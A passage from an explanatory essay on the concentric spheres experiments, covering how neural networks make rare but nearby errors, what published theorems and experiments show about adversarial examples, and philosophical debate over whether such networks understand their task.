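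One analysis divides a network's error into noise it has learned, directions it has failed to learn, and inaccuracies in the directions it has learned. In the spheres task, an unlearned direction corresponds to a coefficient of zero.

### A network with too few units for its input

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. This network cannot classify every point correctly, however long it trains. Its matrix W₁ has only 1,000 rows, so at most 1,000 of the multipliers dᵢ can be nonzero, and at least half of the 2,000 coefficients must be zero. Any point on the outer sphere that lies entirely along the axes with zero coefficients has a sum of zero, so the network classifies it as "inner".

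Its estimated error rates were nevertheless 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Testing 20 million random points would almost certainly reveal no errors. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that making no errors can require a much larger network than making very few.

The network must overcount the remaining axes to compensate for those it ignores. Applying the previous section's formula in reverse to the two error rates gives an average of about 0.75 for all 2,000 coefficients. If exactly half are zero, the rest average about 1.5, well above the upper limit of 1, so most of the non-zero coefficients are incorrect too. Cheng's formula gives much the same value. With half the coefficients fixed at zero, squared loss is lowest when the others are almost exactly twice their true size, because the errors then nearly cancel in the sum.

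In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analyse training on a continuous supply of normally distributed inputs, where some directions influence the target more than others. The network learns the directions one after another, starting with the strongest, and a direction with half the strength takes twice as long to learn. The number of hidden units limits how many directions the network can learn, so a narrow network leaves the weakest unlearned, and more training does not remove the resulting error.

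*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed set of noisy examples, a network with p hidden units keeps the p largest coefficients of the noisy matrix and sets the others to zero. This can be an advantage because a wider network may use its additional units to fit noise. In the paper's setting, a network of the best limited width improves with more data at the best rate possible for any method. The paper does not prove the result for networks narrower than their input, but the result matched simulations with 400 dimensions. Both papers again assume squared loss.

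In the spheres task, all directions are equally strong, so which half of them the network ignores must depend on the random initial weights and on chance variation in the training data.

### How much of the input a model can ignore

Gilmer and colleagues study a simpler model to find out how wrong the coefficients can be while the answers stay correct. The model adds up only the first k of n squares and compares the total with a threshold t, so k of its coefficients equal 1/t and the rest are zero.

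Let f = k/n be the share of the axes that the model uses. The average coefficient is then f/t, and the estimated error rates on the two spheres are equal when this average is in the middle of the permitted range, at 0.796. The best threshold is therefore about f/0.796. With that threshold the variance of the coefficients is

v = 0.796² · (1 − f)/f

Inserting this into the earlier formula for the number of standard deviations, with g = 0.204, gives the estimated error rates below.

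| Share of axes ignored | 500 dimensions | 2,000 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 50% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| 75% | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 90% | 9% | 0.4% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

When a model uses only a small share of the axes, its accuracy depends almost entirely on the number it uses rather than the total. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as informative for a large country as for a small one. A model that uses 1,000 axes has an estimated error rate of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹, however many it leaves unused.

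Gilmer and colleagues describe a model in 3,000 dimensions that uses only half of its input and has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. This estimate is cautious, since the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²² for this case and reaches 10⁻¹⁴ only when the model ignores 62% of the axes. In 2,000 dimensions, a model that ignores 62% of the axes has an estimated error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ by the exact beta distribution. Both rates are far too low for ordinary testing to detect.

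### A classifier that is blind to one coordinate

Ignored axes are harmless while inputs are random, but they are a serious weakness once someone can change the inputs. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this on the spheres task with a classifier that computes a point's length from all its coordinates except the last. The classifier labeled every point in the paper's test correctly. With 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3, its error rate would be about 10⁻²⁸, because it errs only when a point on the outer sphere has more than a fifth of its squared length on the last axis.

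The researchers then moved every inner-sphere point to the outer sphere by changing only its last coordinate. Accuracy fell to chance because the classifier still answered "inner" for all the moved points and was right only about the half that had started on the outer sphere. A typical coordinate of an inner-sphere point is about 0.04, and the last one has to grow to about 0.83 to make this move. The resulting point is on the outer sphere, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

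Jacobsen and colleagues designed that classifier to be blind. To find out whether trained networks develop the same weakness, they used invertible networks, which turn an input into an equally long list of numbers from which one can calculate the input exactly. A few of these numbers, the logits, determine the answer. The rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables, do not affect it. One can therefore combine the logits of one input with the nuisance variables of another and run the network backwards to get a new input, which is certain to receive the same answer as the input that supplied the logits.

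They trained such a network on 500,000 points from spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, and it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the nuisance variables, and the network's answer stayed the same. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables alone, also reached 100% accuracy, and its answer did change when points moved this way. The nuisance variables therefore contained the information that the first classifier needed, but that information had no influence on its answer.

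The same method worked on images. Using a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the nuisance variables of another. Each resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the widely used VGG19. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for a standard, non-invertible network, although the logits matched only approximately.

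### Why cross-entropy allows this, and a proposed remedy

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the weakness to cross-entropy. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let y be the correct class, x the input, s the logits and r the nuisance variables. Since an invertible network loses no information,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; r | s)

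The first term on the right is the information the logits contain about the class. The second is the information the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Minimising cross-entropy increases the first term. Once the logits identify the class of every training input, the second term is zero, and the loss doesn't push the network to use any other evidence, even if it is just as good. In the spheres task, the sum of 499 squares already identifies the sphere for practically every random point, so including the last square has no noticeable benefit.

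Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the class from the nuisance variables, while training the main network to make this prediction fail. Any information about the class then has to pass through the logits. The researchers call the new loss independence cross-entropy, and they add a term that encourages the logits and the nuisance variables to be independent.

On MNIST, training with the new loss left the ordinary test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39%, but removed much of the information about the digits from the nuisance variables. A classifier trained on those variables had an error rate of 0.34% when the network was trained in the standard way, slightly better than the logits themselves, and 27.7% when it was trained with the new loss. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the nuisance variables still contained considerable information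 about the digits.

A harder test used versions of MNIST whose training images contained an extra clue to the digit. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images either lacked the clue or paired it with digits at random, so only a network that had also learned the digits' shapes could do well.

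| Training method | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three had error rates of about half a percent or less on the training images. The improvements of up to 38 percentage points that Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise come from comparing the last row with the first, which differ in the type of network as well as the loss. For the same invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points in one version and 14 in the other. The network still misread at least a third of the digits, though the shapes it needed were fully visible in the training images.

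A theorem also supports the remedy. If the nuisance variables contain no information about the class, then under certain assumptions the logits keep all the information about the class when the source of the inputs changes. One assumption is that knowing the nuisance variables does not make the logits more informative about the class.

Cancelling coefficients can violate this assumption. Suppose the logit depends on the invented network's sum, with weights of 1.2 and 0.4, and the nuisance variables record the point's direction from the origin. A random point's direction is independent of which sphere it is on, so the new loss has nothing to remove. If the inputs then change to points that lie along single axes, the sum no longer identifies the sphere reliably. An inner point on a heavily weighted axis has a sum of 1.2, while an outer point on a lightly weighted axis has a sum of only 0.68.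 The sum and the direction together would give the point's distance from the origin, and therefore its sphere, but the network uses only the sum.

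## Why very rare errors lie close to almost every input

In the invented network with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4, a typical inner-sphere point is only 0.26 away from an error, although random testing would take years to find one. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors that were both rare and nearby in trained networks. They proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, errors of a given frequency cannot all be far from typical points.

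Researchers first reported adversarial examples in 2013, in image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly. After a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels, the picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it incorrectly.

The error set is the set of all inputs the model gets wrong, and its measure, q, is the probability that a random input belongs to it. The distance to the nearest error is how far a typical input must move to reach that set. The puzzle is that q and this distance are both small for many image classifiers.

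One popular explanation was that adversarial examples lie off the data surface, among inputs unlike any in the training data. The spheres task can test this directly, because a point's length shows whether it is on a sphere.

### A search that stays on the sphere

The search starts at a random point that the network classifies correctly. It computes the direction in which a small change to the coordinates raises the loss fastest, and takes a step of 0.01 in that direction. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the input. The step usually moves the point off its sphere, so the search then rescales the point to its original length. This returns it to the sphere, so the correct answer stays the same. The search repeats this process up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error.

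The search does not always find the nearest error, so the measured distances may be too long but not too short. No known method finds the nearest error efficiently for every network.

Gilmer and colleagues ran this search on a more conventional network than the quadratic one. It had two hidden layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. After training on 50 million fresh points in 500 dimensions, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, and its average loss on new points was below 10⁻⁹. Yet the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

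The researchers also drew the decision boundary on flat slices through the centre, where each sphere appears as a circle. On a random slice, the boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. On a slice through an error found by a full 1,000-step search, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as "inner". On a slice through two such errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle.

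The researchers tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 100 dimensions. Below 100, the search eventually found no errors, although this does not prove that there were none. At 100, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7.

### A bound that holds for every model

Theorem 5.1 in the paper limits how far away errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere, with q at most one half, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

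Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − q) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability q. The proof has three steps.

1. Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, the one farthest from typical points is a spherical cap, the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut. The mathematicians Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved this in 1977. Errors scattered in many patches would be close to more of the surface than a single round patch.
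2. Put the cap's centre, its pole, on the first axis, so that the cap contains all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. A single coordinate of a random point approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap with share q therefore has h ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n.
3. Most random points have a first coordinate near 0, which puts them near the equator. Their distance from the cap is therefore about h.

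For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so h is 0.104 and the cap's edge is only 6° from the equator. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a latitude of 78.5°, and a point on the equator is 1.27 radii from it. The cap in 500 dimensions can extend almost to the equator and still contain only 1% of the surface because nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

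The paper's proof sketch multiplies the distance by √2, which changes only the constant. Without that factor, the formula closely matches distances the researchers measured on simulated caps and gives the following values.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest mean distance, 500 dimensions | Greatest mean distance, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.048 |
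| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.093 |

Making errors rarer moves them away very slowly. Starting from an error rate of 1%, doubling the distance requires about 6,000 times fewer errors.

The theorem does not depend on a model's coefficients, layers or training. The wrong coefficients determine which points a quadratic network misclassifies, but any other error set of the same size would also have to be near most points. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, the only way to make a model much more robust is to reduce its error rate. They also conclude that adversarial examples are not a special class of input, since most errors of a reasonably accurate model are close to a correctly classified point. The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, such as the perfect quadratic network.

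Nearby errors can still be hard to find for an attacker who can only submit inputs and observe the answers. For quadratic networks on the spheres task, Głuch and Urbanke argue that the number of queries needed for an attack half as damaging as the best possible one grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

### Sixty trained networks against the bound

The theorem gives a maximum distance, and a network's errors could be much closer than that. To measure the actual distance, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions. These were versions of the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. They trained each type on five sizes of training set, from 1,000 points to an unlimited number, with four runs per size. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the mean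 distance to an error from 100 searches with a smaller step.

The measured distances were always close to the maximum possible at the observed error rate. A few were slightly above it, which the researchers attribute to measurement noise. The three types of network gave similar results despite their very different sizes. The observed error rates are enough to explain how close the errors are to the inputs.

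The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because a million points are too few to measure their error rates. The ReLU network whose errors are 0.18 away made no mistakes on 10 million inner-sphere points, so its error rate there is very probably below 3 in 10 million. A cap that small would be at least 0.22 away. For the invented network, the corresponding cap would be about 0.37 away, while the actual errors are 0.26 away. In both cases, the errors are closer than the theorem requires, though not by a large factor.

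### Handwritten digits do not follow the bound

Gilmer and colleagues then asked whether anything similar could hold for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They looked for a set of images that would be rare but far from typical ones. They found the direction in pixel space along which the training images vary most, made a flat cut across it with 1% of the images on the far side, and took the far side as their set. They used the test images to measure the set's size and distance, and compared them with those of the error sets of two real networks.

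| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed cut, direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Standard convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Network trained on adversarial examples | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Constructed cut, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

On a sphere, all directions are alike, so every cap of a given size is equally far from typical points. But MNIST images vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the distance depends heavily on where the errors are. Given the first row, no theorem can show that every error set of 1% must be closer than 6.59. The standard network's errors are at about a fifth of that distance, so its error rate alone cannot explain its vulnerability.

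The third row also breaks the pattern of the spheres. That network makes twice as many errors as the standard one, but the errors are nearly four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat below 5.0, because the attacks may have missed closer errors. They also note that the constructed set is not the error set of any trained model, so a stronger bound might still hold for the boundaries that networks learn.

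### Errors just off the data surface

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) object that the spheres experiment used too few training points for its surfaces, and argue that adversarial examples arise even when a network classifies the whole data surface correctly. They emphasise codimension, the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the data surface. A sphere in 500 dimensions has a 499-dimensional surface, so its codimension is only 1. If photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, many more directions lead off that surface than off the sphere.

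To isolate this effect, they placed two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces with increasing numbers of extra dimensions. Although 1,000 training points densely covered each circle, standard networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. At each of the four codimensions they examined, from 1 to 500, between 88% and 97% of the alterations pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the data surface.

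Training on altered examples did not fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, the data lay on two parallel planes 2 units apart. Attacks with alterations smaller than 1 still succeeded against networks trained to resist alterations of up to 1, especially at high codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors under the same attacks.

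The complaint about sampling is correct, but no one could collect enough points to fix the problem. Their theorem guarantees that a nearest-neighbour classifier gets both spheres right if every point has a training point of its own class within 0.3. In 500 dimensions, this would take more than 10²⁶⁰ training points. With any feasible number, the classifier would misclassify nearly the whole outer sphere, because a random outer point is typically 1.64 from an inner training point and 1.84 from an outer one. The quadratic network classified both spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points, because its form suits the task.

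The other objection is that the sphere theorem covers only errors on the data surface. A network with no errors on that surface can still have errors right next to it, and the theorem does not explain those.

### Turning an accurate classifier into a robust one

If a classifier is already very accurate, one can use it to build another that provably resists small alterations. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* describes the procedure:

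1. Divide the input space at random into cells less than 0.3 across. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so no cell contains points from both.
2. To classify an input, find its cell and take a majority vote of the original classifier's answers on random data points in that cell.

A cell's vote is wrong only if the original classifier misclassifies at least half of the data there, so the procedure at most doubles the error rate. An input well inside its cell keeps its answer after any small alteration because the altered input is still in the same cell. The random division makes it unlikely that any given input is near a cell wall, where a small alteration could change the answer.

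If the original error rate is δ, changes of size ε can cause errors on at most a fraction 2δ + C·ε·n of the inputs, where C is a constant. The guaranteed distance therefore shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 5.1. The paper argues that its guarantee is close to optimal in some cases, but its argument assumes that widening a cap by ε multiplies its size by about (1 + ε)ⁿ. This greatly overestimates the growth of a cap whose edge is already near the equator, so a better guarantee may be possible.

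The method is also impractical for this task, because the vote needs data points from each cell and covering the 500-dimensional spheres takes more than 10²⁶⁰ cells. A less demanding version takes a vote among the original classifier's outputs at arbitrary points in the input's cell. It has no comparable guarantee, because an accurate classifier can behave unpredictably away from the data.

### Why image classifiers are still vulnerable

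Later theorems extend the sphere argument to other data, under conditions that real images may not meet. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews several of them. One shows that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples if the data distribution is sufficiently concentrated in the way that a high-dimensional sphere is. Another shows that even perfect classifiers have them if the inputs fill a high-dimensional cube and no class is too densely packed anywhere. A third result shows that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough part of the input space. Theorem 5.1 of the spheres paper applies only to classifiers that make errors, although the review describes the paper as proving that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples.

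Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry and doubts that it alone explains practical adversarial examples. Images are not spread uniformly over a sphere, and straight-line distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Zhao also cites tasks where enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no algorithm of a certain broad type can find it efficiently.

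Similar geometry affects untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers inputs with a vector of d numbers at each position. For almost any choice of random weights, a change of about 1/√d of the input's length can flip the sign of the output. The proof relies on the fact that rotating the input does not change the distribution of a random network's outputs. It also needs a large d, but a colour photograph has only three numbers at each pixel.

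Another theory is that networks rely on brittle features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this theory does not directly explain adversarial examples that neither add nor remove such features.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at everything a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

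(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and it equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, whose small colour images have 3,072 pixel values each, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The values were similarly high for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and were no lower for a string of gibberish than for "a photo of a bedroom". Most of the sampled images look like noise to people.

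A simple model shows why a set with so many dimensions would be close to every image. Suppose the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Each pixel value contributes an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid's centre. A large enough ellipsoid can reach the image along its own d dimensions but not along the others, so the average squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is at least (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

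Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions that were farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In these networks, the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, produced some samples that people could recognise as horses, dogs or deer.

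The correlation is clear, but it does not show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. Both could result from the same training on altered images. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to real photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95% on ordinary photographs, so for robust networks the threshold selects unusually strong examples of a class.

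A class region can have as many dimensions as the input space without being close to the other class. In the spheres task, the classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 assigns a 500-dimensional ball to the inner class, but every point on the outer sphere is at least 0.15 away from that ball.

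## Whether the network misunderstands its task

Gilmer and colleagues did not define "misunderstanding", and the arithmetic of the coefficients does not show whether the word applies. They suggested that image classifiers could also learn correlations that give excellent results without a human level of understanding.

### The case for "misunderstanding"

A rule that measures length gives every point on a sphere the same total, but the learned rule's total varies with the point's direction. In the invented network with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4, the total ranges from 0.4 to 1.2 on the inner sphere and from 0.68 to 2.03 on the outer sphere. Because these ranges overlap, no threshold would let the rule classify every point correctly.

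The resulting errors certainly exist, since anyone can calculate where they are, and they fall on inputs that belong to the task. A point on one of the axes is as much a part of the sphere as any other. People can argue about whether an altered photograph is still a fair example of its class, but the right answer for a point on the sphere is beyond dispute.

Suppose every item in a shop should cost £1, but the shopkeeper charges £1.50 for half of them and 50p for the rest. A mixed basket comes to roughly the right total, but most people would still say the shopkeeper has the prices wrong.

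### The case against it

Each price matters separately because some customers buy a single item. It is hard to think of a similar reason why an individual coefficient would matter. Training adjusts the network according to its logit, which depends only on the total, and a user sees only the answer. An analyst derives the coefficients afterwards, since they are not among the network's learned numbers, and then judges each one by a standard that neither training nor use applied to it.

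The network's total is a good measure of squared length. For example, a network's coefficients might average 0.796 with a standard deviation of 0.28, the spread that fits an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Dividing its total by 0.796 typically gives a result within about 2% of a random point's squared length. This also works for lengths that never occurred in training. The network's totals would put random points of length 2, 3 and 10 in the right order, which a stored list of training examples could not do.

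An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ is also far lower than any practical standard requires. If the network were tested on a billion random points per second, the first error would take about 3,000 years to appear on average. The exponent is unreliable, but even a rate millions of times higher would be negligible.

Someone who denies that the network misunderstands its task can also object to either way of defining misunderstanding. If unequal weights are enough, then a network whose coefficients are scattered between 0.6 and 0.99 misunderstands the task too, even though it never gives a wrong answer on either sphere. If only wrong answers count, the only evidence of misunderstanding is a set of points that random sampling will never reach.

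### What the defence assumes

The probability that the network errs on a randomly drawn input is 10⁻²⁰. This justifies trusting its next answer only if the next input is also drawn at random from the same distribution. Someone who knows the coefficients can choose inputs that make the network fail every time, and a gradient search can find such inputs without anyone knowing the coefficients.

Even without an attacker, the cases put to a model may be selected for being unusual. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who asks an AI model about a perplexing case. The doctor is asking because the case is unusual, so the model's score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark is of limited help. Its record on similar cases might be more useful, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is trying to identify. Queloz and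 Beckmann conclude that a track record cannot justify trust in a new case unless one also considers the process that produces the answers.

That conclusion is too strong for random points on the spheres. Each new point is drawn independently from the same distribution as the 20 million test points, so the network's test record alone is a good reason to trust its answer, whatever happens inside the network. The argument applies when someone chooses a case because of something about it, as in the doctor's situation.

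More data of the same kind cannot remove the problem. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) considers a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays but relies on how the patient is positioned. If positioning matches the diagnosis in every population anyone can test, this network and one that relies on signs of disease make identical predictions on all the available data. A single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the two, but the available data include no such patient. Someone has to create the case, for example by altering an image, and must already know which features belong to the disease.

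In the spheres task, a point along one axis serves the same purpose as that patient. It is easy to construct because the formula for length shows exactly which changes should matter.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the task is. The network does about as well as anything could if the task is to classify points drawn uniformly from the two spheres, but it fails if the task is to classify every point on them. Gilmer and colleagues use both standards, since they estimate error rates under the uniform distribution but call a network perfect only if it makes no errors.

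### An internal model that tracks real regularities

Several philosophers have recently proposed definitions of understanding that do not require a human mind. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
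- This model systematically tracks the property, without memorising examples.
- Stable "bridge principles" link the model to the target. For a neural network, these include the way inputs become numbers and the way outputs become answers.
- The system can use the model to derive approximately correct claims about the property.

The quadratic network does well on this list. Its total is an internal model of squared length, the links from coordinates to total and from total to answer are fixed, and the answers are nearly always right. But it has probably also absorbed accidents of its training set. A network trained on a different million points should have about the same average coefficient, but its high and low coefficients should lie along different axes. Freeborn considers storing such accidents a mark of memorisation, and it normally makes performance worse on new data. Here it barely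 affects performance because the accidental parts cancel.

Freeborn also proposes a test for memorisation. One changes the target in ways that should not affect the property, and checks whether the prediction stays the same:

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω))

Here ω is a situation, π is a change that does not affect the property, and p̂ is the system's prediction. The condition should hold for every situation in the intended domain and every such change. For the spheres, the obvious changes are rotations.

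Randomly rotating a correctly classified point changes the answer only about as often as the network misclassifies random points, so the network passes if rotations are chosen at random. But if any coefficient is above 1, every correctly classified point on the inner sphere can be rotated to a point the network misclassifies, so the network fails the test as written. Freeborn asks for "some degree of stability" and treats understanding as a matter of degree, which suggests that rare exceptions would matter little. The definition does not specify whether exceptions that are easy to construct should matter more.

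Whether a network misunderstands its task also depends on which property is considered. Freeborn trained a small network on 262,144 points in and around a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The network learned a surface made of flat pieces, but it had exactly one hole, and Freeborn credits the network with understanding that feature. By the same reasoning, a quadratic network whose coefficients are all positive gets the proportions of the spheres' boundary wrong but its overall form right, since an ellipsoid is a closed surface with an inside and an outside.

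The surface is closed in large part because people chose the quadratic form. Freeborn raises the same issue about a model of the orbit of Mars that has Kepler's assumptions built in. The quadratic form does not always guarantee a closed surface. In the 2,000-dimensional network with too few hidden units, the boundary extends to infinity along every axis with a coefficient of zero, so even its overall shape is wrong. That network still almost never errs on random points.

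### Is its understanding fractured?

In the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, Freeborn argues that deep networks often have real understanding, but that it falls short of a scientific ideal in which a few explicit, general principles account for many cases. Freeborn lists five characteristic shortcomings, some of which fit the quadratic network better than others.

| Form of fracturing | What it means | Does it fit the quadratic network? |
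|---|---|---|
| Symbolic misalignment | The internal coordinates differ from the natural variables of the task | Hardly, since any set of perpendicular axes suits a sphere equally well |
| Non-reducibility | Many locally effective mappings replace a few general principles | No, one formula covers every input |
| Local fracturing | A small change can cross an internal boundary and bring a different mapping into play | No, the formula has no internal boundaries |
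| Proxy-dependent fragmentation | The model relies on regularities that hold only in the training distribution | Yes, the total separates the spheres only for points that spread their length widely |
| Representational fragmentation | Many units share and mix the underlying factors | Yes, each hidden unit mixes all 500 coordinates |

"Distorted" would describe this network better than "fractured". The network applies a single rule that has the right general form but the wrong numbers. By contrast, Freeborn is mainly describing networks of ReLU units, which join many flat pieces into one surface.

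Freeborn's explanation of why such solutions are common fits the spheres experiments better. Flexible networks can represent many imperfect solutions, gradual improvement tends to find these early, and once the loss is low, further training does little to reorganise the network. The run that started from a perfect quadratic network was more extreme, because training led away from a flawless solution. Freeborn expects more unified solutions when training also favours simplicity, for instance through weight decay, and when the task has a simple rule that the network can represent, as the spheres task does.

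### Understanding as compression

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) starts from what the concept of understanding is for. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, but past results show only part of what someone can do, since two people with the same record may handle new cases differently. Judging whether someone understands is a quicker way to find people who will stay competent when conditions change.

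On their account, a system understands a domain if it has a model of the domain's structure that helps to predict and compress data. They measure compression by a total description length:

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A model that predicts well makes L(D | M) small, because only what it fails to predict needs recording. The model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D | M) is less than the length of the data alone.

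One can apply this to the labels of the million training points. Each label is equally likely to be "inner" or "outer", so listing them takes a million bits. The previous calculations gave an average cross-entropy of 0.0013 for a network with a spread of 0.28. With that network the labels would take only about 1,900 bits, but one must also describe the network. At eight bits each, its 125,251 free numbers take about a million bits, so the network saves nothing on the training set alone. It saves a great deal on larger sets, because the same description works for any number of further points.

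The correct rule needs only two numbers, one for the shared coefficient and one for the confidence, and it predicts at least as well as the network. The extra numbers that make the network's coefficients unequal lengthen the description without improving the predictions. Queloz and Beckmann call strong prediction from a complex, illegible model "opaque understanding". The quadratic network is complex, but an analyst can read it with standard algebra.

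Proposed signs of understanding include accurate prediction, success on hard cases and errors that follow a pattern. The network predicts accurately but fails on hard cases, if those include points along a single axis. Its errors are highly patterned because the coefficients determine where they fall. One could interpret this pattern as showing the limits of a reasonable simplification, that the length of each input is spread across many axes. But which axes are high and which are low is an accident of training, so the pattern only partly supports the claim that the network understands its task.

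### Sound wholes made of unsound parts

The strongest recent argument for judging only the whole comes from Queloz and Beckmann's paper on polyphony, their word for the way several mechanisms of uneven quality jointly produce a language model's output. They say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts whose relations roughly match the relations that matter in the task. The match must be more than accidental, and the parts must be ones that would reliably give correct answers over a stated range of cases. The input must also activate these parts correctly, and they must control the output.

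Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a network's whole method is crude because one part of it is. Their example is a language model that adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, about 92, with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. For this reason they also object to the word "fractured", which suggests that something whole has broken.

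Their argument undermines the direct inference from "most coefficients are incorrect" to "the network does not understand". The network's total matches the squared length because training tightly controls the average coefficient. The network seems to qualify as sound for random points.

In the addition example, each part contributes a different piece of true information about the answer. The parts of the quadratic network instead make similar contributions with different errors, which cancel only if the input's length is spread widely enough. The circuitry is therefore not sound over the whole of both spheres. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for this, since any claim of understanding must state its range, but it gives no reason to prefer one range to the other.

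They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably that circuitry governs the output). The quadratic network has only one mechanism, which determines every answer, so any shortfall in its understanding must be one of depth.

### Two models that agree on every input

In the cases so far, a wrong coefficient has always led to a wrong answer for at least one input. The harder case is two models that give the same answer to every input but compute it differently.

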